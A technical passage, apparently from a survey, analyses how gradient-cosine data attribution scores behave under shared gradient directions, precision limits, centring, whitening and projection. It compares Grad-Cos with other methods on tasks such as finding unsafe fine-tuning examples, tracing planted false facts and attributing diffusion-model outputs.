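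### A common mean plus noise

Suppose each gradient is the sum of a mean $m$, which all examples share, and a part of its own:

$$g_i=m+\varepsilon_i.$$

The individual parts $\varepsilon_i$ are independent, average to zero and have an average squared length $v$. For two different examples, every product that involves an $\varepsilon$ averages to zero, so the expected inner product is $\|m\|^2$. The expected squared length of each gradient is $\|m\|^2+v$. If the noise spreads over many dimensions, inner products and lengths stay close to these averages, and

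$$\cos(g_i,g_j)\approx\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2+v}\qquad\text{(derivation)}.$$

With a squared mean length of 9 and a noise variance of 1, the cosine is about 0.9. If the noise spreads evenly over 10,000 dimensions, about 95% of pairs have a cosine between 0.897 and 0.903 (derivation).

Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, use the cosine between two tasks' gradients to decide when a helper task is good for the main one. They simulated both of the extreme cases to see whether the cosine would vanish in high dimensions. For two random vectors with zero mean, it quickly fell to 0 as the dimension grew. For two noisy copies of the same vector, it stayed high. The noise cancels in the inner product but still lengthens both vectors, so it lowers the cosine, although they say it doesn't affect the estimate. If the noise has the same average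 squared length as the common vector, the cosine settles near ½ however many dimensions there are (derivation).

Training limits how strongly loss gradients can share a direction. At a minimum of the average training loss, the training gradients average to zero (derivation). Cosines between loss gradients can therefore be uniformly high only if the model hasn't converged, the training objective includes a penalty term, or the examples differ systematically from the training set as a whole. Nearly equal scores are more likely with gradients from early in fine-tuning, or with the feature cosine, because feature vectors don't have to average to zero.

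### Where a shared direction comes from

One source of nearly equal scores is activations that can't be negative. Suppose each ReLU unit receives an independent input from a standard normal distribution. Its output has a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and a mean square of ½, so two unrelated feature vectors have a cosine of about $1/\pi$, or 0.32 (derivation). Unrelated images can therefore have moderately similar feature vectors even before the network is trained.

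Language-model features often share a much stronger direction, a property called anisotropy. *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026) measured it in a language model that answers questions by giving a probability for each option, without generating text. The model computes a feature vector with 2,560 entries for each question. The paper compared 256 related pairs of each kind with unrelated pairs, then repeated the comparison after subtracting the mean vector from each side. The last column shows how often the related item was the nearest of 256 after this subtraction. Guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time.

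| Pair | Raw cosine, related / unrelated | Centred cosine, related / unrelated | Related item nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question and a yes/no question about its answer | 0.995 / 0.993 | 0.46 / −0.01 | 28.9% |
| Two paraphrases | 1.000 / 0.996 | 0.86 / 0.02 | 93.0% |
| Search query and matching passage | 0.950 / 0.947 | 0.23 / −0.01 | 11.3% |
| Image and its annotated content | 0.962 / 0.961 | 0.20 / 0.00 | 3.5% |

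In the first row, $1-\cos$ averaged 0.0051 for related pairs and 0.0071 for unrelated ones. The formula above implies that the shared direction accounts for more than 99% of the squared length of these vectors (derivation). The vectors do contain information about which questions belong together, but it appears only in the third decimal place of the raw cosines. These vectors are features, not loss gradients, so the numbers apply directly only to the feature cosine.

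Repeated wording adds directions that remain after subtracting one overall mean. The model answered 99.6% of these multiple-choice questions correctly, yet a question's vector was closer to the vector for a yes/no question about a wrong option, whose answer is "no" (centred cosine 0.54), than to the vector for one about the correct option (0.46). Ding and colleagues point out that the yes/no questions share the same evidence and template, and that other vectors in the model determine the answer. Searching by feature cosine here would find questions about the same text rather than questions with the same answer. Fixed instructions, start markers and a common answer format can similarly give loss gradients a shared direction.

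### The dispute over layers

Yeh and colleagues blame the last layers for another kind of shared information. As with the biases in their news classifier, large gradients from different examples cancel out there but still count in the score. Their measure of cancellation for a set of weights $W$ is

$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_i\|\nabla_W L(z_i)\|}{\|\Delta W\|},$$

where $\Delta W$ is the resulting change in the weights. It equals 1 when all the gradients point the same way and grows without limit as they cancel.

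If $\Delta W$ is proportional to the sum of the gradients, as in plain gradient descent, then $1/C^2$ is the average cosine over all pairs of examples, weighted by gradient length (derivation). Strong cancellation, meaning a large $C$, therefore implies a low average cosine. Gradients in late layers can still have a shared direction, because two examples with similar features and opposite residuals have gradients along the same line but with opposite signs.

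Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute that cancellation identifies the best layers. In the three language models they tested, $C$ averaged 2.2 to 3.5 for the word embeddings and 3.1 to 20.5 for the classification head, the final layer that chooses a label. These correspond to average cosines of roughly 0.08 to 0.21 for the embeddings and 0.002 to 0.10 for the heads (derivation). But across models and layer groups, $C$ had little or no correlation with how well the resulting scores worked.

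They also prove that weights with extreme cancellation can help tell examples apart. If a mislabelled example and a correct one have exactly opposite gradients for a weight, the gradients cancel completely, but their signs distinguish the two examples.

To compare layers, Vitel and Chhabra added wrong labels to eight language-understanding datasets and fine-tuned four models with between a few hundred million and 7 billion parameters. They scored the training examples with one group of layers at a time, removed the lowest-scoring 30% and retrained, repeating each setup with ten random seeds. The results differed by model:

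- In RoBERTa-Large, cosine worked best in layers 12–17 of 24, while the unnormalised dot product worked best in the embeddings, in line with Yeh and colleagues.
- In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, cosine in the middle layers was among the best of all combinations of method and layer.
- In Mistral 7B, cosine in the first half of the network came just behind the best combinations.
- In Llama-3.2 1B, no method in any layer beat removing examples at random.

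When scores were averaged over the validation examples, the classification head generally did worst, and in Mistral the best layers beat the worst by 10–15%. When each validation example instead voted for the training examples to remove, the dot product from the head rose from 12th place to 1st in Mistral and from 10th to 2nd in RoBERTa. The head's scores evidently contained useful information that averaging hid. Voting often made cosine worse, so it isn't a general remedy.

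Yeh and colleagues tested scores on one prediction at a time, whereas Vitel and Chhabra wanted a single ranking of bad examples for a whole validation set. A direction that all validation examples share makes it harder to explain one prediction, but may be useful for cleaning a dataset. Neither result establishes which layer to use for Grad-Cos in a new model.

### When a narrow range matters

A narrow range of scores is not a problem by itself. Adding the same number to every score, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes neither the ranking nor the LDS (derivation). Scores of 0.9951 and 0.9950 rank two examples just as well as 0.9 and 0.1, provided the difference is real and the computer can store it.

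The gap between related and unrelated questions in *Bongard* is 0.0020. The table compares it with the spacing between neighbouring values just below 1 in three common number formats (derivation).

| Number format | Spacing just below 1 | Gap of 0.0020, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 0.0039 | 0.5 |
| float16 (16 bits) | 0.00049 | 4 |
| float32 (32 bits) | 0.00000006 | about 34,000 |

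In bfloat16, every cosine from about 0.9942 to 0.9980 rounds to 0.9961, which would give many related and unrelated pairs the same score. In float16, the two averages remain distinct but are only about four rounding steps apart. Storing the gradients themselves in 16 bits changes the scores much less, because rounding errors in thousands of entries mostly cancel. This holds only if the software adds up the products and stores the result in 32 bits.

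Storing one gradient per training step also saves memory, but it gives every episode in a step exactly the same score. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* did this in some of its experiments. Cosine easily identified steps in which the model had learned something, but among the episodes from those steps, its precision in three runs was 0.473, 0.451 and 0.460, against 0.472, 0.468 and 0.432 for chance. No similarity measure could have separated episodes within a step, because their stored gradients were identical.

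### Subtracting the mean

An obvious remedy for a shared direction is to subtract the mean training gradient $\bar g$ from every training gradient. For Grad-Dot, this achieves nothing:

$$\langle g(z),g(z_i)-\bar g\rangle=\langle g(z),g(z_i)\rangle-\langle g(z),\bar g\rangle.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $i$, so every score for a given test example falls by the same amount and the ranking stays the same (derivation). The cosine ranking can still change because subtracting the mean also changes the length of each training gradient.

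In this example, the test gradient is $(10,2)$ and the three training gradients have a mean of $(10,0)$. The last column subtracts that mean from the test gradient as well.

| Training gradient | Dot product | Dot product, training centred | Cosine | Cosine, training centred | Cosine, both centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (11, 0) | 110 | 10 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0 |
| Q (12, 3) | 126 | 26 | 0.999 | 0.707 | 0.832 |
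| R (7, −3) | 64 | −36 | 0.824 | −0.832 | −0.707 |

Q ranks first under the raw cosine, but centring only the training gradients moves P to the top. This happens because P differs from the average training example only along the shared direction, and the uncentred test gradient still points mostly in that direction. Centring the test gradient too puts Q first again and reduces P's score to 0. Centring only one side can therefore make a cosine ranking depend more on the shared direction. Ding and colleagues avoid this by centring each side on its own mean, which requires more than one test example.

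Centring the test gradients can also change the Grad-Dot ranking. It subtracts each training example's average score over all the test examples from each of its scores (derivation), so a training example that scores highly for every test example loses its advantage.

### Whitening by inverse curvature

Centring removes a single vector. Whitening instead shrinks every direction in which gradients vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little. Let $H$ be the Hessian or an approximation to it, such as the average of $g(z_i)g(z_i)^\top$ over the training set. Whitening replaces each gradient $g$ with $H^{-1/2}g$, and the cosine becomes

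$$\frac{g(z)^\top H^{-1}g(z_i)}{\sqrt{g(z)^\top H^{-1}g(z)}\,\sqrt{g(z_i)^\top H^{-1}g(z_i)}}.$$

The numerator is an influence function, up to sign. Suppose gradients typically have size 10 along one direction and 1 along another, so whitening divides the first entry by 10. For a test gradient of $(10,1)$, the training gradient $(10,-1)$ has a raw cosine of 0.98 and $(2,1)$ has 0.93. After whitening, their cosines are 0 and 0.83, so the order reverses (derivation).

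RelatIF, which Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite introduced in 2020, divides an influence function by a measure of the training example's overall effect on the model. In one version, that measure is $\sqrt{g(z_i)^\top H^{-1}g(z_i)}$, so this version gives the same ranking as the whitened cosine. TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues introduced in 2025 to trace facts in language models, also compares whitened gradients scaled to length 1, but gives less weight to directions that many test outputs share.

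Whitening almost eliminates a common mean. If the noise in the earlier example with 9 and 1 is spread evenly over 10,000 dimensions, whitening lowers the expected cosine from 0.9 to about 0.0001 (derivation). The scores then depend on the many directions in which gradients vary little, some of which may contain only noise. Methods usually add a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $H$, which limits how much whitening amplifies these directions.

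### Training examples that score highly for every output

When test gradients share a direction, the same training examples can rank near the top for every output, even if individual cosines are low. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* measured this in two families of music generators, MusicGen and InspireMusic, each in two sizes. If musicians were paid according to these scores, the same tracks would earn money from almost every generated song.

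The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 ten-second segments of music and generated 480 outputs. For each output, they rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training segments. They averaged each segment's scores over all outputs and calculated the share of the total variance that these averages explain. This share equals the average correlation between the scores for two outputs, counting each output's correlation of 1 with itself (derivation). If the scores for different outputs were unrelated, the share would be 0.002.

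| Method | MusicGen, small | MusicGen, large | InspireMusic, base | InspireMusic, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.106 | 0.131 | 0.360 | 0.403 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.106 | 0.128 | 0.359 | 0.401 |
| LoGra (approximate influence function) | 0.059 | 0.070 | 0.132 | 0.134 |
| TRAK, $\lambda=1$ | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.042 | 0.036 |
| TRAK, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.022 |

Dividing by gradient length, as Grad-Cos does, made almost no difference. Earlier work, including the CIFAR-10 results of Hanawa and colleagues, attributed high scores across all queries to long gradients. Here, however, a segment's average Grad-Dot score had a rank correlation of only −0.06 to 0.15 with its gradient length, so removing the effect of length couldn't fix the problem. LoGra and TRAK, which weight the gradients by approximate inverse curvature, had a much smaller shared part, and a smaller $\lambda$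 reduced it further.

The output gradients were far from parallel. After each was scaled to length 1, their mean had a length between 0.19 and 0.29, which corresponds to an average cosine of only 0.03 to 0.08 between the gradients of two outputs (derivation). If training gradients varied equally in all directions, the correlation between two outputs' Grad-Dot scores would be about equal to that cosine. The actual correlations were 2.5 to 5 times as high, so the training gradients must vary unusually strongly along the direction the outputs share (derivation), and whitening shrinks directions of this kind.

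The shared part of the scores reflects a real effect on the model. The researchers removed the 3,000 segments with the highest average scores and fine-tuned again. All four models then gave the original outputs a lower average likelihood than they did after the removal of 3,000 random segments. The drop was larger with TRAK's choices than with Grad-Dot's in every model. In log-likelihood per token, it was 0.0034 against 0.0018 for the small MusicGen, and 0.0188 against 0.0117 for the larger InspireMusic. The shared part was smaller in TRAK's scores but identified more influential segments, so its size doesn't measure how good a method is. The researchers didn't run this test for Grad-Cos.

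Subtracting the shared part therefore helps show which training data mattered for one song in particular, but it discards information about what shaped the model as a whole. The remaining scores still include parts that only some outputs share. The researchers sorted the outputs into 12 clusters with similar remaining scores, and for Grad-Cos the cluster averages explained another 11–21% of the variance, compared with about 2% for random clusters. These clusters had little to do with genre, since two outputs in the same Grad-Cos cluster came from the same genre 10–12% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. When the researchers instead grouped outputs by genre and subtracted the group averages, about half of the top 50 segments for each output changed.

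### Nearly perpendicular gradients

In large models, the cosines are usually all close to zero instead. Two random directions in $k$ dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt k$, which is about 0.00003 for a billion parameters. Real gradients don't spread evenly over these dimensions, but cosines between unrelated examples can still be very small. As with high cosines, whether the ranking is any good depends on the size of the errors in the scores.

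Compressing the gradients is one source of error. A full gradient takes as much memory as the model, so attribution methods often multiply it by a random matrix with $k$ rows and keep the $k$ numbers that result. Suppose two gradients of length 1 are perpendicular and the matrix entries are independent standard normals. Each row turns the two gradients into two independent standard normal numbers, whose product has mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging these products over the $k$ rows estimates the cosine with variance $1/k$, so the typical error is $1/\sqrt k$. For a true cosine of $c$, the typical error after renormalising is about $(1-c^2)/\sqrt k$ (derivation).

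| Numbers kept ($k$) | Typical error, true cosine 0 | True cosine 0.9 | True cosine 0.993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.088 | 0.017 | 0.0012 |
| 16,384 | 0.0078 | 0.0015 | 0.0001 |
| 65,536 | 0.0039 | 0.0007 | 0.00005 |

Projection hurts most when the gradients are nearly perpendicular. With $k=128$, about 35 of 100,000 unrelated training examples would score above 0.3 by chance, enough to fill a list of the top 20 (derivation). With $k=65{,}536$, none would. Repeating the run with the same random seed doesn't reveal these errors, because the same random matrix reproduces them.

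*Which Rollout Taught It That?* avoids projecting to 128 dimensions for this reason. It estimates that doing so would add noise of about 0.09, comparable to the signal, and instead compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers. The researchers had trained a model to answer one nonsense word with another. In three runs, the gradient for the second word had cosines of 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 with a target gradient built from that word's occurrences in the model's own responses. An error of 0.09 could have hidden the cosine of 0.114. When they instead built the target by placing the word at the start of a reply, the cosines were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111, a larger change than projection noise would have caused.

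The signal was also much weaker in gradients for whole responses, because averaging over all the tokens dilutes the contribution of the few important ones. Using more dimensions can't recover the lost signal.

Very small cosines can still be useful when averaged over enough measurements. In Atari experiments, Du and colleagues switched off the helper task when its cosine with the main task fell below 0.02 in one game and 0.01 in two others. They first smoothed the cosine using a running average with a weight of 0.001 on each new measurement. If the measurements' errors are independent, this reduces the noise by a factor of about 45 (derivation). Attribution rarely allows so much averaging, because a typical comparison has only a handful of checkpoints or training runs for each pair of examples.

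### Comparing scores with random pairs

A cosine of 0.03 may be high or low, depending on what unrelated examples score. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured gradient cosines to find out whether two texts with the same meaning train a language model in the same way, and so waste training data as exact copies do. They took 1,000 educational web texts of up to 2,000 tokens and made altered versions of each by swapping 5% of the characters, deleting 5% of the words, capitalising every other character, or translating the text into Chinese, French or German. They then computed the cosine between the full gradients of each text and its altered versions.

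For comparison, they paired unrelated English texts at random many times and recorded the mean $\mu^-$ and standard deviation $\sigma^-$ of the cosines. If $\mu^+$ is the mean for a given alteration, then

$$z=\frac{\mu^+-\mu^-}{\sigma^-}$$

gives the separation in standard deviations. They also computed the AUC for telling altered versions from unrelated texts by their cosines.

The mean-plus-noise model needs one more term to describe this experiment. Kazdan and colleagues split a gradient into a global mean, a part that depends on meaning and a part that depends on surface form. Let their average squared lengths be $a$, $b$ and $s$. If the parts are independent and spread over many dimensions,

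$$\cos_{\text{unrelated}}\approx\frac{a}{a+b+s},\qquad \cos_{\text{same meaning}}\approx\frac{a+b}{a+b+s}\qquad\text{(derivation)}.$$

With values of 1, 2 and 97, unrelated texts score 0.01 on average and texts with the same meaning score 0.03. Although these averages are small, they can give an excellent ranking if the scores vary little within each group. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.005, $z$ is 4 and the AUC is above 0.99. If it is 0.05, $z$ is 0.4 and the AUC is only about 0.61.

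Kazdan and colleagues found that in small or weak models, several kinds of altered text had no higher cosine with the original than unrelated texts did, and sometimes had a lower one. The random pairs were all in English, so a text could be more similar to an unrelated English text than to its own translation. Larger and more capable models consistently gave higher cosines to texts with the same meaning. The AUC was near 0.5 early in training and rose as training continued, and larger models reached a given AUC in fewer steps.

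The study of answer formats left open whether a question's gradient resembles that of its own rewritten version. Kazdan and colleagues compared pairs of this kind and found that meaning affects gradient similarity, at least in capable models trained on every token of a text. But they didn't vary the answer format, so meaning could still matter less when the loss covers only a short answer. Their results also suggest caution about using a small model to compute scores for a large one, because the small model's cosines may mostly reflect language and capitalisation even if the large model's don't.

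## How the cosine score performs against ground truth and other methods

Grad-Cos usually beats Grad-Dot at finding training examples of a particular kind, such as unsafe answers, but Grad-Dot is usually better at predicting how a finished model would respond to a little more training. When researchers retrain image generators on parts of their data, the two scores perform about equally, and both do far worse than methods that also use curvature. The studies measured different things, so these results are compatible.

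### Further training

Wei and colleagues compared eight gradient-based methods against further training on six datasets. Two are small tables with numerical targets, the strength of concrete and the energy efficiency of buildings. FICO and Folktables are larger tables with yes/no targets, such as whether a person earns over $50,000. The other two are CIFAR-10, which contains images, and SST-2, which contains film review phrases labelled positive or negative. The models were small networks for the tables, a ResNet-9 for the images and BERT for the text.

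The researchers left out 100 training examples one at a time (50 for images and text) and averaged each resulting change in test loss over 100 random seeds. For each test example, they subtracted the mean effect over the left-out examples, so the measured effects add up to zero. They graded each method by the cosine between its scores and the measured effects.

This grade treats some uninformative scores differently from LDS. A constant score gets exactly 0 instead of an undefined value. For other scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the grade is

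$$\text{Pearson correlation}\times\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\mu^2}}\qquad\text{(derivation)}.$$

Scores that track the effects perfectly but cluster around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.03 would get only 0.03. This could have put Grad-Cos at a disadvantage, but the results looked similar with Spearman correlation, which ignores the mean.

Grad-Dot started among the best methods and was generally ahead of Grad-Cos, although their curves coincided on the concrete dataset. Both got worse as training continued. Wei and colleagues suggest that the decline is faster when the model is further from convergence, because its parameters move further and the first-order approximation becomes inaccurate. Influence functions declined less with longer training but never matched the early peak of the first-order scores.

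Every method did much worse on CIFAR-10 and SST-2. On CIFAR-10, a few examples raised the test loss considerably when left out, and hardly any lowered it much. Grad-Cos scores followed this pattern more closely than Grad-Dot scores did. But the researchers sorted each list by size before comparing them, so the resemblance doesn't show that Grad-Cos gave high scores to the right examples.

On SST-2, the same two training phrases had the largest effects on almost every test example. One was "outnumber the hits by three-to-one", which is hard to recognise as negative because "hits" is usually a positive word. A score that ranks the same few examples first for every prediction can therefore measure sensitivity correctly without explaining any particular prediction. Hard examples tend to have long gradients, so dividing by their length may push these examples down the ranking, but Wei and colleagues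 didn't test this.

Grad-Dot's advantage is limited to sensitivity, since none of the gradient-based scores tracked retraining from scratch on the two regression datasets.

### Filtering unsafe examples

Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary chat examples, fine-tuned a language model on the mixture, and tried to find the unsafe ones by comparing every training example with 10 to 30 other unsafe examples. They did this separately with unsafe data from ToxicChat, XSTest-response and JailbreakBench. In their "homogeneous" setting, the rest of the training data is ordinary chat. Their "heterogeneous" setting adds 66 to 121 safe examples, such as refusals of harmful requests.

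The metric is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Each unsafe example has a share of examples ranked at or above it that are unsafe, and AUPRC is roughly the average of these shares. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets less than 0.01 here. The table gives averages over the three datasets, with the homogeneous setting first. LESS is the cosine score that uses Adam steps, computed here at a single checkpoint.

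| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.522 / 0.326 | 0.550 / 0.302 | 0.371 / 0.234 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.584 / 0.466 | 0.686 / 0.510 | 0.567 / 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.704 / 0.515 | 0.695 / 0.481 | 0.627 / 0.372 |
| Feature cosine | 0.672 / 0.498 | 0.759 / 0.597 | 0.989 / 0.585 |

Grad-Cos has a higher average than Grad-Dot in all six comparisons. On individual datasets, it does better in 15 of 18 comparisons and ties in one. It does worse in the other two, both on ToxicChat with the 8-billion-parameter model, where it scores 0.280 against Grad-Dot's 0.470 in the homogeneous setting and 0.223 against 0.289 in the heterogeneous one. Feature cosine does better than Grad-Cos in every column of the table, and it needs no gradients.

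The added refusals help show what the scores detect. If a score ranked all the unsafe examples and refusals above ordinary chat, but ordered those two groups randomly relative to each other, its expected AUPRC would depend only on the number of each. The table compares this value with the heterogeneous results for the three models, in the same order as above.

| Dataset | Unable to tell unsafe from refusal (derivation) | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
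|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.61 | 0.19, 0.20, 0.29 | 0.36, 0.23, 0.22 |
| XSTest-response | 0.37 | 0.39, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.60, 0.77, 0.70 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.43 | 0.40, 0.37, 0.09 | 0.43, 0.53, 0.40 |

On XSTest-response, Grad-Cos clearly distinguishes harmful answers from refusals, while Grad-Dot does about as well as a method that can't tell them apart. On JailbreakBench, Grad-Cos is also close to that level for two of the models. Without the refusals, both methods found the JailbreakBench examples almost perfectly with the two smaller models. Jiao and colleagues think this may be because the data is highly structured. The result probably reflected the kind of prompt or the style of the text more than harmfulness. On ToxicChat, the scores are well below 0.61, so ordinary chat must also have ranked above many of the unsafe examples.

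Jiao and colleagues also checked whether removing the examples they found made the model safer. They used LESS to represent the attribution methods, removed its 30 top-ranked examples and retrained. GPT-4o then rated the new model's responses to harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of responses that received the worst rating for Llama-3.1-8B in the homogeneous setting.

| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
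|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| Top 30 by feature cosine removed | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Top 30 by LESS removed | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| Ordinary chat only | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |

Removing the examples LESS chose led to safer models in all three cases, even though feature cosine was far better at detecting unsafe examples. Perhaps some unsafe examples affect the model more than others, and LESS finds more of those. But the results look noisy. Nearly all of the 30 JailbreakBench examples removed using feature cosine must have been unsafe, given its AUPRC of 0.980, yet the harmful share rose from 60% to 74%. On ToxicChat, removing LESS's examples gave a safer model than training on no unsafe data at all.

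### Tracing false facts

For a second retrieval test, Jiao and colleagues taught models false facts. For each entity in a set, they changed the answers in half of the training examples about it, for instance from "Italy" to "Canada". When a model gave the false answer to a new question, they searched for the altered examples that had caused it. Recall@50 is the share of these altered examples that appear among the 50 highest-ranked training examples. The mean reciprocal rank, given second, is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first altered example.

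| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 0.31 / 0.77 | 0.24 / 0.68 | 0.31 / 0.83 |
| Feature cosine | 0.38 / 0.79 | 0.55 / 0.76 | 0.63 / 0.97 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.47 / 0.77 | 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.23 / 0.30 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.58 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.97 |

Grad-Cos again beats Grad-Dot, by a wide margin on the largest model. However, the test may favour any score that is high for examples with the same answer. In the published example, the training question asks where a cheese was created and the test question asks where a man died, but the altered answer to both is "Canada". A label-only score does well on the identical class test of Hanawa and colleagues for a similar reason.

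The results were very different on FTRACE, an older benchmark in which the supporting examples share many words with the question. With Llama-3.1-8B, recall was 0.866 for BM25, 0.257 for Grad-Cos, 0.036 for LESS and 0.013 for Grad-Dot. But when Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top 10 examples and retrained, the model gave 39.3% of the facts correctly without BM25's examples and 29.3% without LESS's. Removing LESS's examples did more damage even though most of them weren't labelled as support, so recall on this benchmark is a poor guide to which examples the model depends on.

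### Selecting training data

Jiao and colleagues tested Grad-Cos, but not Grad-Dot, for choosing training data. They selected 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them, and measured its accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average of three runs) | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| Grad-Cos | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
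| Feature cosine | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |

Neither gradient-based method beat random selection on any benchmark. Xia and colleagues, by contrast, found that LESS beat both random selection and feature similarity with Llama-2-7B. The newer experiment used a stronger model, a different data pool, and gradients from one checkpoint instead of several, so it's hard to say which change mattered. The three random runs on MMLU ranged from 59.4 to 60.9, so some of the smaller differences are probably noise.

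When used to select pretraining data, Grad-Cos beat random selection by less than one percentage point on average over seven tasks, about the same as BM25. The researchers estimate that selecting data with Grad-Cos and training on it took 11 times as much computation as training on a random selection.

### Paraphrases and the model's own answers

*Select or Project?* tests whether Grad-Cos can match a rewritten example to its original. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased 988 prompts and answers from the fine-tuning data of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Grad-Cos then compared the full gradient of each paraphrase with those of five similarly worded training examples, one of which was the original. The original had the highest cosine 99.3% of the time. Some of the failures occurred because GPT-4o-mini had carried out an instruction instead of rewording it, for example by translating a sentence.

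They then kept the paraphrased prompts but had the fine-tuned model write its own answers. Accuracy dropped to 21.8%, and guessing would give 20%. With 988 queries, a difference this small could easily occur by chance (derivation). Accuracy reached about 36% when they used only a small set of weight matrices, but they chose those matrices for their accuracy on the same queries, so that figure is optimistic.

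The researchers call the paraphrase test a necessary condition. A score that can't pick out the original from similar examples is unlikely to rank influence reliably. Passing the test doesn't show that a score ranks influence reliably, because the study didn't retrain any models. The study also didn't compare Grad-Cos with Grad-Dot, so it can't show whether normalising helped.

Jiao and colleagues saw a similar drop when they compared training examples with the model's own unsafe responses instead of reference answers. With Pythia-1B, the AUPRC of Grad-Cos fell from 0.647 to 0.006 on XSTest-response and from 1.000 to 0.003 on JailbreakBench, no better than random. They attribute the drop to noisy gradients.

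Part of the reason may be mathematical. Suppose a model gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$. The average gradient over answers sampled with these probabilities is zero, apart from its sign:

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0\qquad\text{(derivation)}.$$

The probabilities of a model's possible answers always add up to 1, so changing the parameters can't change their sum. This means that the gradients of answers sampled from the model average to zero, even though a single sampled answer has a gradient. The average therefore has no direction to compare with the gradient of the original training example. A reference answer from another source doesn't have this problem.

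Neither study tested this explanation, and it is exact only if the loss is summed over tokens and the answers are sampled without filtering. Jiao and colleagues kept only the most harmful responses, whose gradients need not average to zero. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, the gradients of generated music shared a weak common direction. Still, both language-model studies found Grad-Cos close to useless in at least one test of explaining a model's own output, which is one of the main uses of attribution.

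### Retraining image generators

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. Its training loss measures how well it predicts the noise in an image, averaged over noise levels, or timesteps. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) used LDS to compare attribution methods for these models in *Diffusion Attribution Score*. Their ground truth was the loss on a given image after retraining the model on random subsets of the data.

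The table gives LDS in percent for images not used in training, with gradients computed at 100 timesteps. CIFAR-2 contains 5,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-10. The researchers fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on the ArtBench datasets, one with paintings in two styles and the other with paintings in five.

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-2 | ArtBench-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
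| Cosine of raw pixels | 7.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Grad-Dot | 5.1 | 1.4 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Grad-Cos | 4.9 | 1.2 | 16.0 | 9.9 |
| TracInCP | 5.5 | 1.3 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| GAS | 5.2 | 1.3 | 18.0 | 10.7 |
| RelatIF | 23.4 | 13.6 | 27.3 | 21.0 |
| TRAK | 23.6 | 13.6 | 27.3 | 21.0 |
| D-TRAK | 33.7 | 20.6 | 32.4 | 27.5 |
| Diffusion attribution score (DAS) | 43.1 | 33.2 | 40.8 | 37.7 |

Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos perform almost identically. Lin and colleagues also report results for generated images and for 10 timesteps, and the difference between the two methods is always within the reported margin of error. TracInCP, which sums dot products over checkpoints, and GAS, which sums cosines, also perform nearly the same.

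Accounting for curvature improves the LDS far more than normalising for gradient length. TRAK, which uses curvature, has an LDS more than four times that of Grad-Dot on CIFAR-2, and RelatIF's extra normalisation makes almost no further difference. Noise in the retrained models can't explain Grad-Cos's low results, since all the methods are scored against the same ground truth. Results were similar for the music generators in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, where Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos were almost identical and TRAK was better than Grad-Dot at finding influential training data.

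Grad-Cos does worse than comparing raw pixels on the CIFAR datasets but several times better on ArtBench, which suggests that its gradients contain information that the pixels don't. Using more timesteps raised its LDS on ArtBench-2, where it was only 7.7 with 10 timesteps. On CIFAR-2, the LDS was about the same with 10 timesteps as with 100.

Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos would rank images almost identically if all the training gradients had similar lengths (derivation). The published tables don't show whether they did. Two methods that perform poorly can also have the same LDS while ranking the examples differently, which may be the case for the CIFAR results.

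*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* includes the same comparison for face photographs from CelebA. Grad-Dot had an LDS of 3.8 on held-out images, and Grad-Cos had 3.7. The paper's own method, which compares small image patches without using the model, had an LDS of 16.9. The paper also lists Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos results for CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10, but these exactly match the 10-timestep results of Lin and colleagues, so they aren't independent evidence.

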